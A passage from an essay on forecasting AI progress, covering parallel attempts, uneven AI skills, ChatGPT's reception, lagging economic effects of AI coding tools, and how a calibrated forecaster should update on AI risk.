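Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. Only one attempt has to work, unlike in the 20-step task, where every step does. The same modest reliability could therefore make an agent very bad at long projects and very good at searching for security flaws.

Running many copies of an AI system on the same task helps only if the developer can easily recognise a success. A program can check whether an attack worked, but if 500 copies each write a business plan and 1% of the plans are good, someone still has to find the five good ones. Extra copies also can't shorten work that has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for laboratory results, even unlimited copies can make the project at most ten times faster.

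### Uneven skills

Readers who see a single score are also inclined to guess a system's other abilities from what they know about people. Someone who can solve research-level mathematics problems can nearly always make coffee and read a chart. AI systems don't have that combination of skills, as their very short time horizons for using a computer by sight show.

Suppose a person and an AI each attempt a job made up of ten different tasks. The person succeeds at each task 80% of the time. The AI always succeeds at eight of them and never at the other two. Both have an average score of 80%, but the person completes the whole job 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and the AI never does. If the AI then learns the last two tasks, its average rises by 20 points, but an observer who sees only finished jobs sees its success rate go from 0% to 100% without warning.

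Someone who did the two missing tasks themselves could have found the same AI very useful earlier. So how fast progress seems depends on whether an observer looks at AI working alone or with people. Users also have to know which tasks those are. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave GPT-4 to some consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, these consultants worked about 25% faster and produced better work than those without it. On a task chosen to be beyond the model, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

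### A new way to use an existing model

ChatGPT surprised the public in November 2022, but OpenAI had finished training its underlying model early that year. Developers could already use closely related models through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI had also shown in January that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions over those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

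ChatGPT added a free web page and further training for conversation, and the training improved the product. But a chart of capability against release date shows no jump that would explain the public reaction. Most people based their idea of AI on whatever they had last tried, which for many was a voice assistant.

Something similar can happen to researchers, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. When someone finds a better way to use a model, its scores can jump above the forecast even though the model hasn't changed. Steinhardt's approach can allow for this only if the past trend already includes such improvements at about the usual rate.

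### When the effects come late

Readers who accept a capability forecast can be surprised by how little changes in practice. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 on research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple model shows how both numbers could be right. Suppose coding takes a fraction f of the work of producing a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but changes nothing else. Releases then increase by a factor of

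1 / (1 − f + f/2.8)

This equals 1.3 if f is about 36%. Then even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. The 36% is only an illustration, because more coding activity doesn't always mean faster coding and 180% is the top of the researchers' range. But it shows that even a perfectly accurate forecast of coding ability could lead to a forecast of software output that is several times too high.

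The same thing happened with electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their layouts around them. The main productivity gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations.

Effects don't always lag, however. AI companies' revenue in 2025 was almost twice what forecasters expected, even though the same forecasters were about right on benchmarks. Revenue can rise as soon as customers start paying, but those customers may need years of reorganisation before they benefit. Forecasters therefore need to predict each effect that readers care about separately from the capability trend.

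### Whether a forecaster can expect to be surprised

A calibrated forecaster expects some surprises, but she can't know which way they will go. If she thinks the outcome has a 70% chance of being above her median, then it isn't really her median, and she should raise it until the chances are even.

Her probabilities should follow the same rule. What she believes now should equal the average of what she expects to believe later, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each belief:

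P(now) = Σ P(evidence) × P(after seeing that evidence)

Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* applies this to people who expect to become more frightened as AI improves. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, thinks an impressive new model is 80% likely to come out this year, and expects that seeing it would raise her estimate to 20%. Even if a disappointing year would lower her estimate to zero, the average of her expected future estimates is 0.8 × 20%, or 16%, which is inconsistent with her current 10%. She should either be more worried today or plan to react less when the model arrives. Carlsmith recommends imagining what it will be like to see very capable AI up close, and worrying accordingly now.

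This still allows some predictable runs of updates in one direction. Suppose her 10% forecast has a 90% chance of rising to 11% next year and a 10% chance of falling to 1%. The average is still 10%, but she will probably revise upwards. Someone who thinks AI progress might stall in any given year is in this position, since each year without a stall slightly raises her forecast. Upward revisions three years in a row don't, on their own, show that she was biased.

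Repeated outcomes above her medians are stronger evidence. Suppose there's a 20% chance that her method forecasts too low, so that 80% of outcomes land above her median, and an 80% chance that it is sound, so that 50% do. If four independent outcomes all land above her median, the chance that her method forecasts too low rises to 62%, and she should raise her next forecast before she sees the result. But if all four depended on the same new model, they count as little more than one outcome, and the chance rises only to about 29%. Past underestimates of AI were concentrated in a few models and quantities, so they are a good reason to raise forecasts of the quantities that forecasters missed, but a weaker reason to raise every forecast about AI.

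Carlsmith's argument also depends on the forecaster's future self being reasonable. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar rule in 1984: people should defer now to the beliefs they expect to hold later. David Christensen objected that someone about to take a drug that will convince her she can fly shouldn't start believing it now. The rule applies only to changes of mind that the forecaster would endorse, so if she expects frightening headlines to sway her, it gives her no reason to worry more today.

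Feeling more afraid of something is also different from thinking it more likely. A patient may be calm when she books an operation and terrified on the morning itself, without changing her mind about the odds. Carlsmith accepted the case for AI risk years before he felt it, and that may partly be because his fear grew while his estimate stayed the same. People who judge the odds by how afraid they feel will underestimate the risk while AI seems remote, and may overestimate it just after a striking model comes out.

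Exponential growth bias is the clearest case for adjusting a forecast in advance, because it is known to make people guess too low. Someone who would guess 15,000 cases when the answer is a million can expect to be surprised, and the same applies to a time horizon that doubles every four months. Since the Swiss students gained little from knowing about the bias, a forecaster should count the doublings and calculate the answer rather than raise a guess until it feels high enough.
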